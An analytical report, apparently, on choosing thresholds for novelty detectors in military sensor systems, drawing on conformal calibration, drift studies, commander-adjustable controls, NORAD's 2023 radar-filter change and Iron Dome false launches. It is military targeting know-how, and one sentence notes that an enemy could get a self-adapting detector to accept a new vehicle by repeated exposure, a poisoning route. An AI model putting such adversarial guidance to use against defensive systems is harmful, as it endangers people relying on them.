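The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that scored every input at random would also meet the guarantee, and it would miss 95% of novelties.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration samples that the engineers might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how much the true rate can vary from one sample to another. With a target of 1% and 1,600 calibration inputs, the standard formula gives a true rate above 1.5% for about one calibration sample in 30. This error does not average out in the field, because every new input gets its p-value from the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If those calibration scores happen to be low, all later inputs look more unusual than they should.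 At a true rate of 1.5%, a crew that had planned for 20 nuisance alerts an hour would keep getting 30. A calibration sample ten times as large makes an error of that size very rare.

### When familiar inputs change

Even a very large calibration sample does not help if inputs in the field stop resembling it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data flagged familiar inputs at 1.94 times the intended rate, because the familiar data had drifted between training and testing. At that rate, the crew that planned for 20 nuisance alerts an hour would get about 39. The drift was in the spread of the measurements, and correcting for a shift in their averages did not help. A squared Mahalanobis distance, for example, grows when inputs scatter more widely, even if their average stays the same.

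Suppose an air-defence battery moves to a new theatre, where haze and unfamiliar terrain raise the scores of familiar inputs by 0.5. At the minimum-penalty threshold of 2.49, nuisance alerts rise from 0.6% to 2.3% of familiar inputs. The crew now gets about 230 nuisance alerts per 10,000 inputs instead of 63, while the number of true alerts stays at 31, so one alert in eight is real instead of one in three. If each miss counts as 5 nuisance alerts, the total penalty rises from 407 to about 574, which is worse than having no detector. This calculation counts every alert on a hazy image as a nuisance, which is too harsh if the haze also makes the classifier less reliable.

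A crew can measure this kind of drift if someone can confirm that a few hundred of the first inputs in the new theatre are familiar. Raising the threshold to 2.99 brings nuisance alerts back to 0.6%. The effect on misses depends on whether the haze has also raised the scores of novel inputs, which the crew cannot determine from familiar inputs. The detector still misses 69% of novel inputs if it has, and 84% if it hasn't.

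Scores can also drift within a single mission. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew built a test for detectors that monitor a learned controller. Their follow-up paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ran 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks. Eight of the 15 flagged a fault in the later part of fault-free runs because their scores changed as the run went on. A threshold set on data pooled from whole runs would presumably give too many alerts at some stages of a flight and too few at others.

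### When novel inputs are subtler than expected

If novel scores average 1 instead of 2, the detector misses 50% of novelties at a threshold of 1.0, up from 16%, and 93% at a threshold of 2.49, up from 69%. The crew could not recognize this from the number of flags. At 2.49, flags per 10,000 inputs would fall from 94 to about 70, but a mission with fewer novelties could produce the same drop.

Some faults are harder to detect than an average novel score of 1 implies. *OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, and scored them by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The best detector for each fault reached 0.999 for noisy sensors, 0.70 for delayed sensor readings, and 0.64 when the spacecraft's dynamics changed only while the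 main engine was firing. In the running example, the last two areas correspond to novel scores that average about 0.7 and 0.5.

### Setting thresholds against unforeseen threats

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well engineers can set a threshold without knowing which threat to expect. They used three collections of small images: everyday objects in 10 classes, everyday objects in 100 classes, and house numbers. They combined each collection with two neural networks and four ways of scoring a network's answers, including a Mahalanobis distance, to make 24 monitors. They ran each monitor against nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three ordinary degradations (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network err.

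For each monitor and threat, the team chose four thresholds. The first used only familiar images. The second added samples of the threat itself, the third instead added samples of the eight other threats as general examples of threats, and the fourth used all of these. The team then tested each threshold on fresh familiar images and fresh samples of the threat.

Choosing a threshold also requires a measure to maximise. The team first used F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified. In 116 of 864 trials, maximising F1 gave a threshold that rejected every image, so they rebalanced the data before using F1 again. They also tried the g-mean, the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers let through.

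The thresholds were best when the team had samples of the real threat, and generic threats were no substitute. When the tuning data contained all eight generic threats, adding the real one made no significant difference because the other samples outweighed it. Thresholds tuned with the g-mean on familiar data alone scored higher on the g-mean than those tuned on the generic mixture, and about the same on F1. In one case that the paper examines closely, the variety of threats had widened the range of scores for both correct and incorrect answers. As a result, tuning with F1 set the threshold too low, while tuning with the g-mean set it too high.

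Dang and colleagues therefore advise engineers who know nothing about the threat to tune on familiar data alone, but that advice does not transfer to a novelty detector. Their monitors had to reject wrong answers, whether or not the image was novel, and the networks got some familiar images wrong, mislabelling about 27% of the test images in the 100-class collection. Familiar data contain no novel inputs, so engineers cannot tune a novelty detector against them and can only use the percentile. The tests also rank the four methods without giving the size of the gaps between them, so a planner cannot derive a miss rate from the results.

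The paper also notes that its best method is awkward, because engineers who had samples of a threat would normally add them to the training data, and the threat would then no longer be novel.

### Error rates at one threshold

Published comparisons of detectors usually give the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all thresholds, but a platform runs at one threshold at a time. The detector in the running example misses 36% of novelties at the default threshold, despite having an area of 92%.

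More recent papers report error rates at a fixed threshold. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report that a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images misses 32% to 91% of novelties on one part of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. They call these misses false positives because a "positive" in their paper is a familiar input. Of the 15 detectors in the follow-up by Mittag and colleagues, the best had an area of 0.958. When the researchers set its threshold to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of fault-free ones, which would be about 256 nuisance alerts on a platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour. They could find that threshold only because they had faulty runs to measure.

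The gap between the average and the single setting is widest when a detector has learned from examples of novelty. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) used 11 public image classifiers and fitted detectors to familiar images together with images from novel datasets. They tested each detector on fresh images from a novel dataset it had already learned from, which is the customary test, and on a novel dataset they had left out of the fitting, which is closer to what happens in the field.

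One detector was a linear fit to all of the classifier's features. Its area under the curve fell from 98.9% in the customary test to 91.7% in the stricter one, and its miss rate rose from 5% to 35% with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. On a second benchmark, the miss rate of the same kind of detector rose from 26% to 80%. A simple score that was not fitted to novel data missed 73%, so learning from examples had made the detector worse at novelties it had not seen.

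### The case that a mission-dependent threshold is false precision

These results support a four-premise argument that a threshold computed for each mission is no better than a single default for all missions.

The first premise is that a threshold cannot be calculated from a cost ratio without the scores of novel inputs. Suppose a strike mission has a cost ratio of 99, an air-defence mission has a cost ratio of 5, and 1 input in 100 is novel on both. If novel scores average 1, 2 or 3, the least-cost threshold is 0.50, 1.00 or 1.50 respectively for the strike, and 3.49, 2.49 or 2.50 for air defence.

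The next premise is that nobody has a sample of those scores before the mission. This is true with a small exception: intelligence officers may have photographs of a new enemy vehicle that the classifier has not learned. Engineers would then do better to train the classifier on them.

The objection also assumes that a detector's results on the available novelties do not predict its results on future ones. Experiments by Dang and colleagues and by Lee and Kang support this assumption for images, but nobody appears to have published a similar test on military sensor data.

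The last premise, that uncertainty about novel scores removes the difference between missions, is weak. In all three cases above, the strike has a lower threshold than air defence. This holds for any two missions with the same prior and the same kind of novelty, as long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score, because a higher cost ratio then always calls for a lower threshold. A planner can therefore tell which crew should have the more sensitive setting without knowing the average novel score.

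The table compares the default threshold of 1.64 with thresholds computed by assuming that novel scores average 2, though the true average may differ. The figures are total penalties per 10,000 inputs, measured in nuisance alerts. With the detector off, the penalty would be 9,900 for the strike and 500 for air defence.

| True average of novel scores | Strike at 1.00 | Strike at default | Air defence at 2.49 | Air defence at default |
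|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,521 | 7,826 | 529 | 865 |
| 2 | 3,141 | 4,071 | 407 | 676 |
| 3 | 1,796 | 1,363 | 216 | 539 |

The mission's own threshold beats the default in five of the six comparisons, even though the assumption behind it is wrong in four of them. So it still makes sense to give different missions different thresholds, despite the objection. But the objection does rule out claiming that 2.49 is right to two decimal places, or promising a commander that the detector will miss 69% of novelties, since the true figure could be 31% or 93%. The objection is stronger when the priors differ between missions, because an error in the prior can reverse the order of the thresholds.

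### Tuning on stand-in novelties

Developers often answer the objection by using objects that the classifier never learned as stand-ins for whatever the enemy may bring. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the choice of stand-in set. They say real novelties are often "unknown unknowns".

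One explanation, from Lee and Kang, is that a detector fitted to a stand-in set can learn to recognise that set instead of learning what is unusual. To test this, they gave detectors the distances from an image to each known class, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. A detector can tell which classes the image is near only if the order is fixed. With 13 numbers drawn from each list, the stricter test raised the miss rate by about 12 percentage points for the fixed-order distances and 6 for the sorted ones. Adding more stand-in sets reduced the problem but did not remove it.

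When Lee and Kang used a stand-in set to choose a single constant, which sets the balance between two parts of the score, the detector did as well on other datasets as the usual test had indicated. The constant only shaped the score, and the threshold still came from familiar images, so this result does not show that developers can tune a threshold the same way. The miss rate at that threshold still depended on the novelty. For the score with no fitting, it was 60% on novel datasets that resemble the familiar classes and 29% on datasets that do not.

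Stand-in novelties are still useful for comparing detectors and for rejecting one that misses even obvious novelties. A miss rate measured on them applies only to those stand-ins, so testers should quote it with the name of the test set.

### Designing for the worst case

A cautious planner could instead assume the subtlest novelty that seems plausible and compute the threshold for that. If the average score of novel inputs could be anything from 1 upwards, the worst case is 1, and the thresholds are 0.50 for the strike and 3.49 for air defence. The strike detector then flags 31% of familiar inputs, while the air defence detector flags fewer than 1% of these subtlest novelties and is in effect switched off for them.

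The answer depends entirely on the floor of 1, which the planner made up. If the floor drops to 0, novel inputs score the same as familiar ones and no threshold can separate them. The least-cost rule is then to check every input if the cost ratio is above 99 and none if it is below. Theory does not supply a floor either. Lee and Kang, citing 2022 work by Fang and colleagues, note that a rule fitted against one kind of novelty is not generally guaranteed to work on another.

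Worst-case design therefore does not work for choosing a threshold, but it does help a commander see when to stop relying on the detector, for instance when a strike is so dangerous that a person should examine every target.

### Updating the threshold from operators' feedback

If the miss rate is unknown before the mission, a crew might estimate it during the mission with the method in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024). People label every flagged input as novel or familiar, along with a small random share of the inputs that the detector let through. If the share is 20%, each missed novelty they find counts as five in the estimate. The software adds a safety margin to the estimated miss rate and chooses the threshold with the fewest nuisance alerts that keeps the estimate plus the margin under a limit, such as 5%.

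Yamada and colleagues extended the method so that the score itself also improves as labels come in. At the start, the method has too few examples of novelties to estimate anything, so it flags every input. In tests on image benchmarks where one input in five was novel, it later kept misses below 5% while letting through far more familiar images than the fixed score could. The mathematical guarantee holds only while the kind of novelty stays the same, and it applies to a slightly different version of the method from the one tested.

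The researchers also changed the novelty halfway through some runs. When the new kind was harder to tell from familiar images, misses exceeded the limit for a time. The version that had adapted its score at first did worse than the one that had not, because it had specialised in the old novelty.

The labelling would be a heavy burden on a mission where novelties are rare. In the running example at a threshold of 2.49, the detector flags about 94 of every 10,000 inputs. Labelling 20% of the rest would take about 1,980 more checks and find about 14 of the 69 missed novelties, but the crew in the earlier example could check only 300 inputs in all. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of novelties, we would need to see it catch 59 in a row. If 1 input in 100 is novel, that takes about 5,900 inputs, and a person has to examine all of them to confirm that the detector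 missed none. The novelties would also need to differ from one another, since a convoy of 59 identical trucks is nearly the same test repeated.

Measuring the miss rate also requires someone to know what each object was. An analyst reviewing survey photographs has the time and the archive to find out, but a battery's crew may never learn what they shot down. Yamada and colleagues assume that expert labels are correct and leave mistaken ones for later work.

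Some detectors avoid the labour by adapting without labels, adding the most familiar-looking inputs to their reference data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that these detectors can contaminate that data with novelties misclassified as familiar. For one class of them, it derives a critical level of contamination at which their behaviour changes abruptly. Reducing the contamination to that level does not reverse the change. An enemy might therefore get the detector to accept a new vehicle by showing it often enough.

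Feedback therefore works for long, repetitive missions in which people can check the detector's decisions afterwards. It does not help with the first encounters with a new object, when the detector's miss rate is still unknown.

### Choosing by nuisance-alert budget alone

The remaining option is to stop using the miss rate and cap nuisance alerts instead, as described earlier. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for AI models on small devices, does this. It learns the normal ranges of eight features of the model's behaviour and flags any run that leaves them, while keeping false alarms on normal runs within a specified limit. A second stage combines flags from successive runs to detect a lasting problem within a few runs.

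Combining several looks at an object also reduces misses under the same cap. The earlier 1% cap, applied to single looks, left 63% of novelties missed. If the crew gets an alert only when at least two of three looks exceed the threshold, the threshold can be set at 1.56 under that cap, and the misses fall to 26%. This calculation assumes that the looks are independent, but successive radar images of one vehicle from nearly the same angle are not independent.

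This is the strongest of the four replies because it needs only familiar data and the conformal guarantee covers it. It can still vary with the mission, since a headquarters with ten analysts can handle more alerts than a two-person crew. A commander who is more worried about misses can also assign extra people to check alerts, which allows a lower threshold.

A detector can meet the false-alarm budget and still miss most novelties. With a 1% budget on single looks, the miss rate is 25% if novel scores average 3 and 91% if they average 1, and the random-number detector would miss 99%. A unit that sets its threshold by budget therefore also needs evidence that the detector can detect novelties, and before the mission that evidence can come only from stand-ins.

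## Settings that commanders can adjust, and two cases of their use

A commander-adjustable setting lets the people using a detector, and not only its developers, change how the platform deals with unusual inputs. Such settings differ in their unit (a raw score, nuisance alerts per hour or a cost ratio), their range, who may change them, and whether a change affects which inputs the detector flags or only what happens after a flag. The commander of an air-defence battery might be able to move a limit on nuisance alerts between 5 and 100 an hour, and so change which inputs the detector flags. A drone squadron might have a fixed threshold, while its headquarters decides before each flight whether a flag stops an attack or is only logged.

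No armed force appears to have published a control that lets commanders adjust the sensitivity of a learned novelty detector. The nearest published examples are a spreadsheet for comparing target-recognition algorithms and a proposed control for a car's camera. The two military cases below concern radar filters in North America in 2023 and a rocket-defence system in Israel in 2018, not learned novelty detectors.

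### What the number on the control means

A raw score is the easiest unit for engineers and the hardest for commanders to interpret. Suppose a detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from two measurements of a vehicle, and both measurements follow a normal distribution. A threshold of 6 then flags 5% of familiar vehicles. If the developers update the detector to use ten measurements, the distances grow because the formula adds up more terms. The crew's control would still read 6, but the detector would flag about 82% of familiar vehicles.

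Crews immediately understand a setting given in nuisance alerts per hour, and developers can convert it into a new threshold score after each update using fresh data from familiar inputs. A cost ratio expresses the commander's own judgement, but to convert it into a threshold, the software needs a prior probability that an input is novel and an assumption about how novel inputs will score.

The choice among the three units also affects how the threshold changes with the mission. In the model with two normal curves, a platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour, 1 in 100 of them novel, has a threshold of about 2.3 whether the commander sets that score directly, allows 20 nuisance alerts an hour, or chooses a cost ratio of 7. The table shows how the threshold would change if the platform had to score 10,000 inputs an hour, or if 1 input in 5 became novel.

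| Commander's setting | Threshold on the original mission | With 10,000 inputs an hour | With 1 input in 5 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 nuisance alerts an hour | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Cost ratio of 7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

In the busier hour, the fixed score and the cost ratio each produce about 100 nuisance alerts. The alert limit holds nuisance alerts to 20, but the detector then misses 81% of novelties instead of 63%, so it becomes less sensitive when the crew has the least time to look for novelties themselves. When 1 input in 5 is novel, the cost ratio lowers the threshold far enough to catch 90% of novelties. The crew would then get an alert about every five seconds, and roughly half of the alerts would be real. The software can make this adjustment only if someone tells it that novelties have become common.

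### A spreadsheet with movable thresholds

In *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Kerns (2007) built an Excel workbook for comparing five target-recognition algorithms. Users can adjust the thresholds, which are set in raw scores.

Each row of the test data records one object and five scores between 0 and 1, which measure how closely the object resembles each entry in a library. Four entries are vehicles, which Kerns named Tiger, Panzer, T-72 and Bradley for convenience, and the fifth is a "clutter" entry meant to catch trees, bushes and animals. The 3,893 runs also include eleven kinds of object that are not in the library.

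These scores measure likeness, so a high score means a familiar object, whereas a high novelty score means an unfamiliar one. One algorithm picks the entry with the highest likeness and returns it if the score reaches the minimum the user has set for that entry. Otherwise it returns "unknown". Raising the minimum therefore has the same effect as lowering a novelty threshold. The user types the minimums into the workbook, which recalculates the answers, error rates and ROC curves and marks the current operating point on each curve. Kerns also mentions a simpler option of low, medium and high thresholds for each target.

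Moving one threshold can change the answers for other targets. In one of Kerns's examples, an object scores 0.70 for clutter, 0.69 for one tank and 0.65 for every other entry, including the Bradley, and every minimum is 0.60. All five algorithms return "clutter". If the user lowers only the Bradley minimum to 0.40, perhaps because Bradleys tend to score low, the two algorithms that compare each score with its own minimum return "Bradley", because the Bradley score is now 0.25 above its minimum and the clutter score is only 0.10 above its own. A third algorithm returns "unknown". With the first two algorithms, a commander who lowered the minimum to find more Bradleys would also get some clutter labeled as Bradleys.

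Kerns's method of entering the prior could suit a novelty detector. The user enters the minimum, most likely and maximum number of each type of vehicle still in the area, and the workbook converts these into probabilities. Kerns reasoned that a decision-maker can more easily judge that at least ten Panzers remain than that at least 3.4% of the targets will be Panzers. Nobody can count vehicles of an unseen type, but an intelligence officer could estimate how many of last week's contacts the analysts had failed to identify.

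The workbook would overstate the performance of a novelty detector, because Kerns counts "clutter" as a correct answer for an object outside the library. The operator's screen shows nothing when the software returns "clutter", so an unfamiliar armoured vehicle could pass unseen and count as a success, when for a novelty detector it would be a miss. Kerns also designed the workbook for choosing an algorithm and its thresholds beforehand, not for use in the cockpit.

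### A control stated as a cost ratio

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) proposes a control that a driver or fleet operator would set as a cost ratio. The software finds vehicles, two-wheelers and people in camera images and draws a box around each, with a confidence score. It does not detect novelty. A miss is a road user without a box, and a false alarm is a box around nothing.

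One study started from conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction. The method uses labelled images to choose a confidence threshold at which the software misses no more than a stated share of objects on average, in this case 20%. When the study calibrated it separately for fog, rain, sand and snow on one collection of images, the software missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from another collection, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Recalibrating for the night brought misses back to the limit but raised false alarms to between 43 and 117 per image. The user of such a system chooses the miss rate and has to accept the resulting false alarms.

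In the proposed control, the user sets the cost ratio itself, written λ. The software applies the least-cost rule to one box at a time and keeps a box if its probability p of being real satisfies

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

At a setting of 10, for example, the system keeps every box that is at least 9.1% likely to be real. By the same formula, maximising F1, which many developers do by default, corresponds to a setting of about 1.8 in this system, so a team that tunes for F1 implicitly treats a missed pedestrian as less serious than two false alarms.

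Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a set of decision trees fitted to 21,831 labelled driving images containing 3.34 million candidate boxes. Their simpler version turns each setting into a single confidence threshold. With this version, giving each kind of weather its own threshold barely changed the total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of one threshold for all weathers. If this holds for military sensors, a unit that sets a cost ratio might not need a separate setting for every combination of mission and weather.

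The setting is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. In fog, 17% of the boxes that the model rated at about 9.1% were real. A user who asked for 10 false alarms per avoided miss therefore got a threshold suited to a ratio of about 5.

A novelty detector would have a bigger problem, because Taylor and colleagues could label every road user in their images, while a planner has no labelled sample of future novelties. Suppose a crew sets a cost ratio of 99, and the software chooses a threshold of 1.0 by assuming that 1 input in 100 is novel and that novel scores average 2. If novel scores really average 1, that threshold suits a ratio of 60, and if they average 3, it suits a ratio of 444. If the average is right but 1 input in 20 is novel, the threshold suits a ratio of 19. In each case the control would still show the 99 that the commander wants, but the detector would be operating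 at a different ratio.

The software could reduce this problem by showing the crew the expected number of alerts beside the setting. Taylor and colleagues calculate the expected number of false alarms without labels by adding up 1 − p over all the boxes the software keeps. In the running example, with a cost ratio of 20, the software would forecast about 71 nuisance alerts an hour on a platform that scores 2,000 inputs. A crew that got 150 an hour would know that some assumption was wrong.

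They also plan a minimum for the user's setting. For each weather condition, testers would find the lowest setting that keeps misses within a certified limit, and the software would use the higher of that value and the user's. The user could then make the system more cautious than the testers had approved, but not less. At least 11% to 18% of objects would still be missed, because the camera software does not find them at any setting. The minimum has not been built and most of the evaluation of the control has not been done, so the paper is better evidence for the design than for its performance.

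### Free dials, presets and bounded ranges

With a free dial, a commander can choose any value, including untested ones. This suits a unit with an engineer on hand and a mission that nobody anticipated. But a tired operator could enter 0.249 instead of 2.49, which in the running example would raise the share of familiar inputs flagged from 0.6% to 40%.

Named presets, such as "survey", "strike" or "air defence", replace the number, and each stands for a stored threshold. Testers can then examine every setting the crew could choose. Presets lose little precision. Suppose the control offers presets for cost ratios of 20 and 99, and a commander's real ratio is 50. The total penalty, counted as before in nuisance alerts, is 14% higher with the preset for 20 than with an exact setting, and 9% higher with the preset for 99. Uncertainty about the scores of novel inputs matters much more than this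 loss.

A preset's name does not show the assumptions behind it. A "strike" preset computed for 1 novel input in 100 would be far too insensitive in a theatre where 1 input in 5 is novel, but the screen would still display "strike". Developers can reduce this problem by displaying the assumed rate of novel inputs next to the name, or by asking for the mission and the expected share of unfamiliar contacts separately.

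A bounded range lets the commander choose any threshold between two limits. It protects against typing errors and settings that would accidentally switch the detector off, but a badly placed limit can do harm. Suppose testers approve only settings that miss at most 40% of novelties, which means thresholds up to 1.75. An air-defence commander with a cost ratio of 5 would choose 2.49 but has to settle for 1.75. The total penalty over 10,000 inputs is then about 597, compared with 407 at 2.49 and 500 with the detector switched off, so this crew would be better off without the detector. The certified range should therefore differ between missions, or the testers should explicitly decide that the crew may turn the detector off.

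Some controls change only the response to a flag, not the threshold. For example, a flag might add a log entry on a survey flight but withhold the label on a strike. The detector's tested error rates then stay valid for both missions, and analysts can compare flags between them. But changing the response can't recover an unfamiliar vehicle that the detector never flagged, so a commander worried mainly about misses has to change the threshold.

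### NORAD's radar filters, February 2023

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, changed the sensitivity of a filter on its radar returns in early 2023 under public pressure. Its officers explained the change in unusual detail. The filter did not score how unusual an object was, so it resembles the clutter filter that runs before a novelty detector. As with a novelty threshold, loosening the filter lets through more objects of interest and more irrelevant returns.

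The change followed the flight of a Chinese surveillance balloon, recounted in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). On 27 January, US Indo-Pacific Command alerted NORAD to a balloon north of the Aleutian Islands. It drifted over Alaska, western Canada and the continental United States until an F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Other Chinese balloons had come near American territory between 2016 and 2020, and NORAD had learned of them from intelligence agencies rather than from its own sensors. These were missed detections that NORAD could not have counted at the time.

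The U.S. Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) is the transcript of a press briefing that Dalton gave on 12 February with General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD. VanHerck explained that radar operators set "velocity gates" to filter out slow-moving clutter, and that a radar displaying everything from zero speed upwards would show far more. He said NORAD had adjusted some of these gates and could also filter by altitude. In the transcript, he wants better fidelity on "smaller objects", but Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the phrase as "slower objects". A speed gate acts directly on slow objects, but NORAD wanted to detect both small and slow ones.

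Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, VanHerck's Canadian deputy, told a parliamentary committee on 17 February that NORAD went back over its data after detecting the Chinese balloon and then "tweaked the filter" to pick up objects with a lower speed and a smaller radar cross-section, which is how large an object appears to a radar (openparliament.ca). He added that lowering the filter risks more false contacts, because radar can pick up birds or dust particles in the wind, and that NORAD would monitor this.

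NORAD made the change itself, based on one confirmed example and a review of recorded data. Reporters asked why it had waited, since the administration had briefed Congress on Chinese balloons the previous August. VanHerck answered that NORAD had not seen a need until it learned from the balloon how slowly such objects move. Dalton said analysts had understood much of the earlier intelligence only in retrospect, and this balloon was different because it had crossed the whole continental United States. Neither official gave the old or new gate values or the date of the change.

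Three more shoot-downs followed within days. On 10 February, an F-22 destroyed an object about the size of a small car off the north coast of Alaska. Another F-22 shot down a cylindrical object over the Yukon the next day. On 12 February, an F-16 hit an octagonal object over Lake Huron with its second missile after the first missed. The missiles cost about $400,000 each.

Officials thought the looser filters had helped to reveal these objects, but they did not claim to have measured the effect. Pelletier said the adjustment was "probably" responsible. Dalton said better radar might "at least partly" explain the increase, and VanHerck also pointed to a heightened alert, so people were looking harder at the same time. President Biden said on 16 February that there was no evidence of a sudden rise in the number of objects in the sky. None of them published a count of contacts before and after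 the change, and VanHerck said he didn't know whether similar objects had crossed unnoticed before. Glesby and Lackenbauer cite the 12 February briefing for the figure that NORAD did not routinely analyse up to 98% of raw radar data, but the Pentagon's transcript does not contain that figure.

An alert can be hard to label even after someone has investigated it. On the evening of 11 February, NORAD sent F-15s to find a slow radar contact that had crossed from Canada into Montana. The pilots found nothing before dark, the radar operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Anyone keeping statistics that night would have recorded a nuisance alert. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared further east. This was the object that the F-16 shot down over Lake Huron, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same one that had crossed into Montana.

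#### From a radar contact to a missile

The decision to fire was separate from the filtering. VanHerck could engage on his own authority only if an object committed a hostile act, such as dropping a bomb, or showed hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into an attacking position. None did, so the two governments decided. They considered whether each object might be surveilling sensitive military sites and whether it endangered civilian aircraft. The Chinese balloon had flown well above airliners, but the Alaska and Yukon objects were at about 40,000 feet and the Lake Huron object at about 20,000. Dalton explained that officials acted "out of an abundance of caution" because they could not establish what the objects were.

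NORAD had therefore loosened its filter just as the two governments became readier to shoot. Either change alone would probably have had milder results. The looser filter would have led to more fighter patrols and more unexplained tracks, and the greater readiness to shoot would have applied to fewer objects.

The three objects were probably harmless. Searchers never found debris from the Alaska object, and the White House said there was no evidence tying it to China. Glesby and Lackenbauer favour the explanation that the Yukon object was a hobby club's balloon, which cost less than $100. The balloon had been aloft for 124 days and was on its seventh trip around the world when it sent its last signal from near the south-west corner of Alaska. Nobody has found the Yukon object's remains either, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

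The evidence on the Lake Huron object is better but still incomplete. Glesby and Lackenbauer report that wreckage from the shore probably came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, and that a Canadian air force document suggested a weather balloon. Canadian police told reporters that the debris was not a national security concern, but according to The War Zone's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed*, they would not confirm whether it came from the object. They said the investigation was still under way, according to CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*.

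These three contacts were closer to correct detections of something unfamiliar and harmless than to nuisance alerts. NORAD's operators did not recognise the objects, and an *Aviation Week* reporter doubted that NORAD had understood the hobby of launching such balloons at all. The least-cost rule allows for this case because it includes the cost of handling a real novelty. When the response involves fighters, tankers, closed airspace and a missile, that cost may exceed the harm that an average novelty would do. If it does, flagging makes matters worse, and the remedy is a cheaper response rather than a different threshold.

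Biden's announced remedy partly took this approach. He asked his national security adviser to lead a government-wide effort that included an up-to-date, accessible database of unmanned airborne objects. With a list of known balloons, operators can dismiss many contacts without a fighter patrol, however the gates are set. It is not publicly known whether NORAD ever restored the old gates. VanHerck and Pelletier spoke of monitoring and continuing the mission, but neither promised to reverse the change.

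### Iron Dome, 2018 and 2015

Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. Its radar tracks an incoming projectile, its software predicts where the projectile will land, and a battery fires interceptors if the predicted point lies in a protected area. In March 2018, the system fired about ten interceptors at machine-gun fire. The commander of Israel's air defences blamed "over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error.

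Together, those two statements imply that the equipment and crews worked as intended, and that the system's settings caused it to classify gunfire as rockets. They are weaker evidence than NORAD's account, because "over-sensitivity" doesn't show who had chosen the setting, whether anyone had recently raised it, or whether anyone lowered it afterwards. They also don't rule out that the software was unable to distinguish the radar tracks of heavy gunfire from those of rockets, in which case no setting could have rejected the gunfire without also missing rockets.

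A single false launch cannot show that a system is too sensitive. Suppose a commander would use 1,000 interceptors to stop one rocket from hitting a town, and each false launch fires ten interceptors at gunfire. The commander would then accept up to 100 false launches for each additional rocket that the more sensitive setting stops. To judge the setting, the air-defence command would need to know how often false launches happen and how many more rockets would have got through at a less sensitive setting. It could estimate both by running recorded tracks of rockets and gunfire through the software at several settings.

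Raising sensitivity can have the opposite effect in a novelty detector. Iron Dome's tracking software classified inputs as rockets too readily, so its sensitivity led to extra launches. A novelty detector running beside it would ideally have flagged the machine-gun fire labeled "rocket" as unfamiliar. If a flag made the battery hold fire, raising the novelty detector's sensitivity would reduce launches, including launches at real rockets with unusual tracks. A commander who heard that "the system is over-sensitive" and turned down every sensitivity control would reduce false rocket labels but let more unfamiliar objects go unflagged. The label on the control should therefore state what a flag does, for example "hold fire on unfamiliar tracks: more often / less often".

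An Iron Dome launch in November 2015 was publicly attributed to a different cause, a system upgrade. If that explanation is right, new software introduced the error, and no commander had asked for a more sensitive system. Lowering the sensitivity might have hidden the fault, but fixing it would have meant correcting the upgrade or returning to the previous version.

The explanation doesn't include what the upgrade changed. An upgrade can cause a false alarm by changing the scores while the threshold's number stays the same, as in the Mahalanobis example. Developers can check for this before release by running the same recorded inputs through both versions, and can then reset every stored preset to produce the error rates the crew is used to. If the control works in raw scores, they also have to tell the crew that the old numbers no longer apply.

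## Rules of engagement as an input to the threshold

Air-defence commanders issue orders that specify how sure a crew must be before it fires. Software could read the current order and set the novelty detector's threshold from it, without asking anyone how bad a missed detection is relative to a false alarm. Nobody appears to have published such software for a novelty detector, so the evidence comes from aircraft identification, air defence and the legal debate about autonomous weapons.

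### What the rules and the control statuses contain

The Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that commanders cannot set permanent rules of engagement. The rules depend on whether the fighting is in friendly, enemy or mixed territory, whether it is in cities full of civilians or over open ground, and what equipment and procedures the allies use.

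Rules of engagement can be very specific. In air combat during the 1991 Gulf War, a pilot could fire only if the other aircraft gave no friendly reply to an electronic query, a sensor positively indicated that it was hostile, and another source, such as a radar plane, confirmed this. The F-18s lacked the equipment to meet these conditions, so they could not take part in this fighting. The board thought the rule may have prompted the later purchase of interrogators for 450 F-18s, at a cost of more than $200 million.

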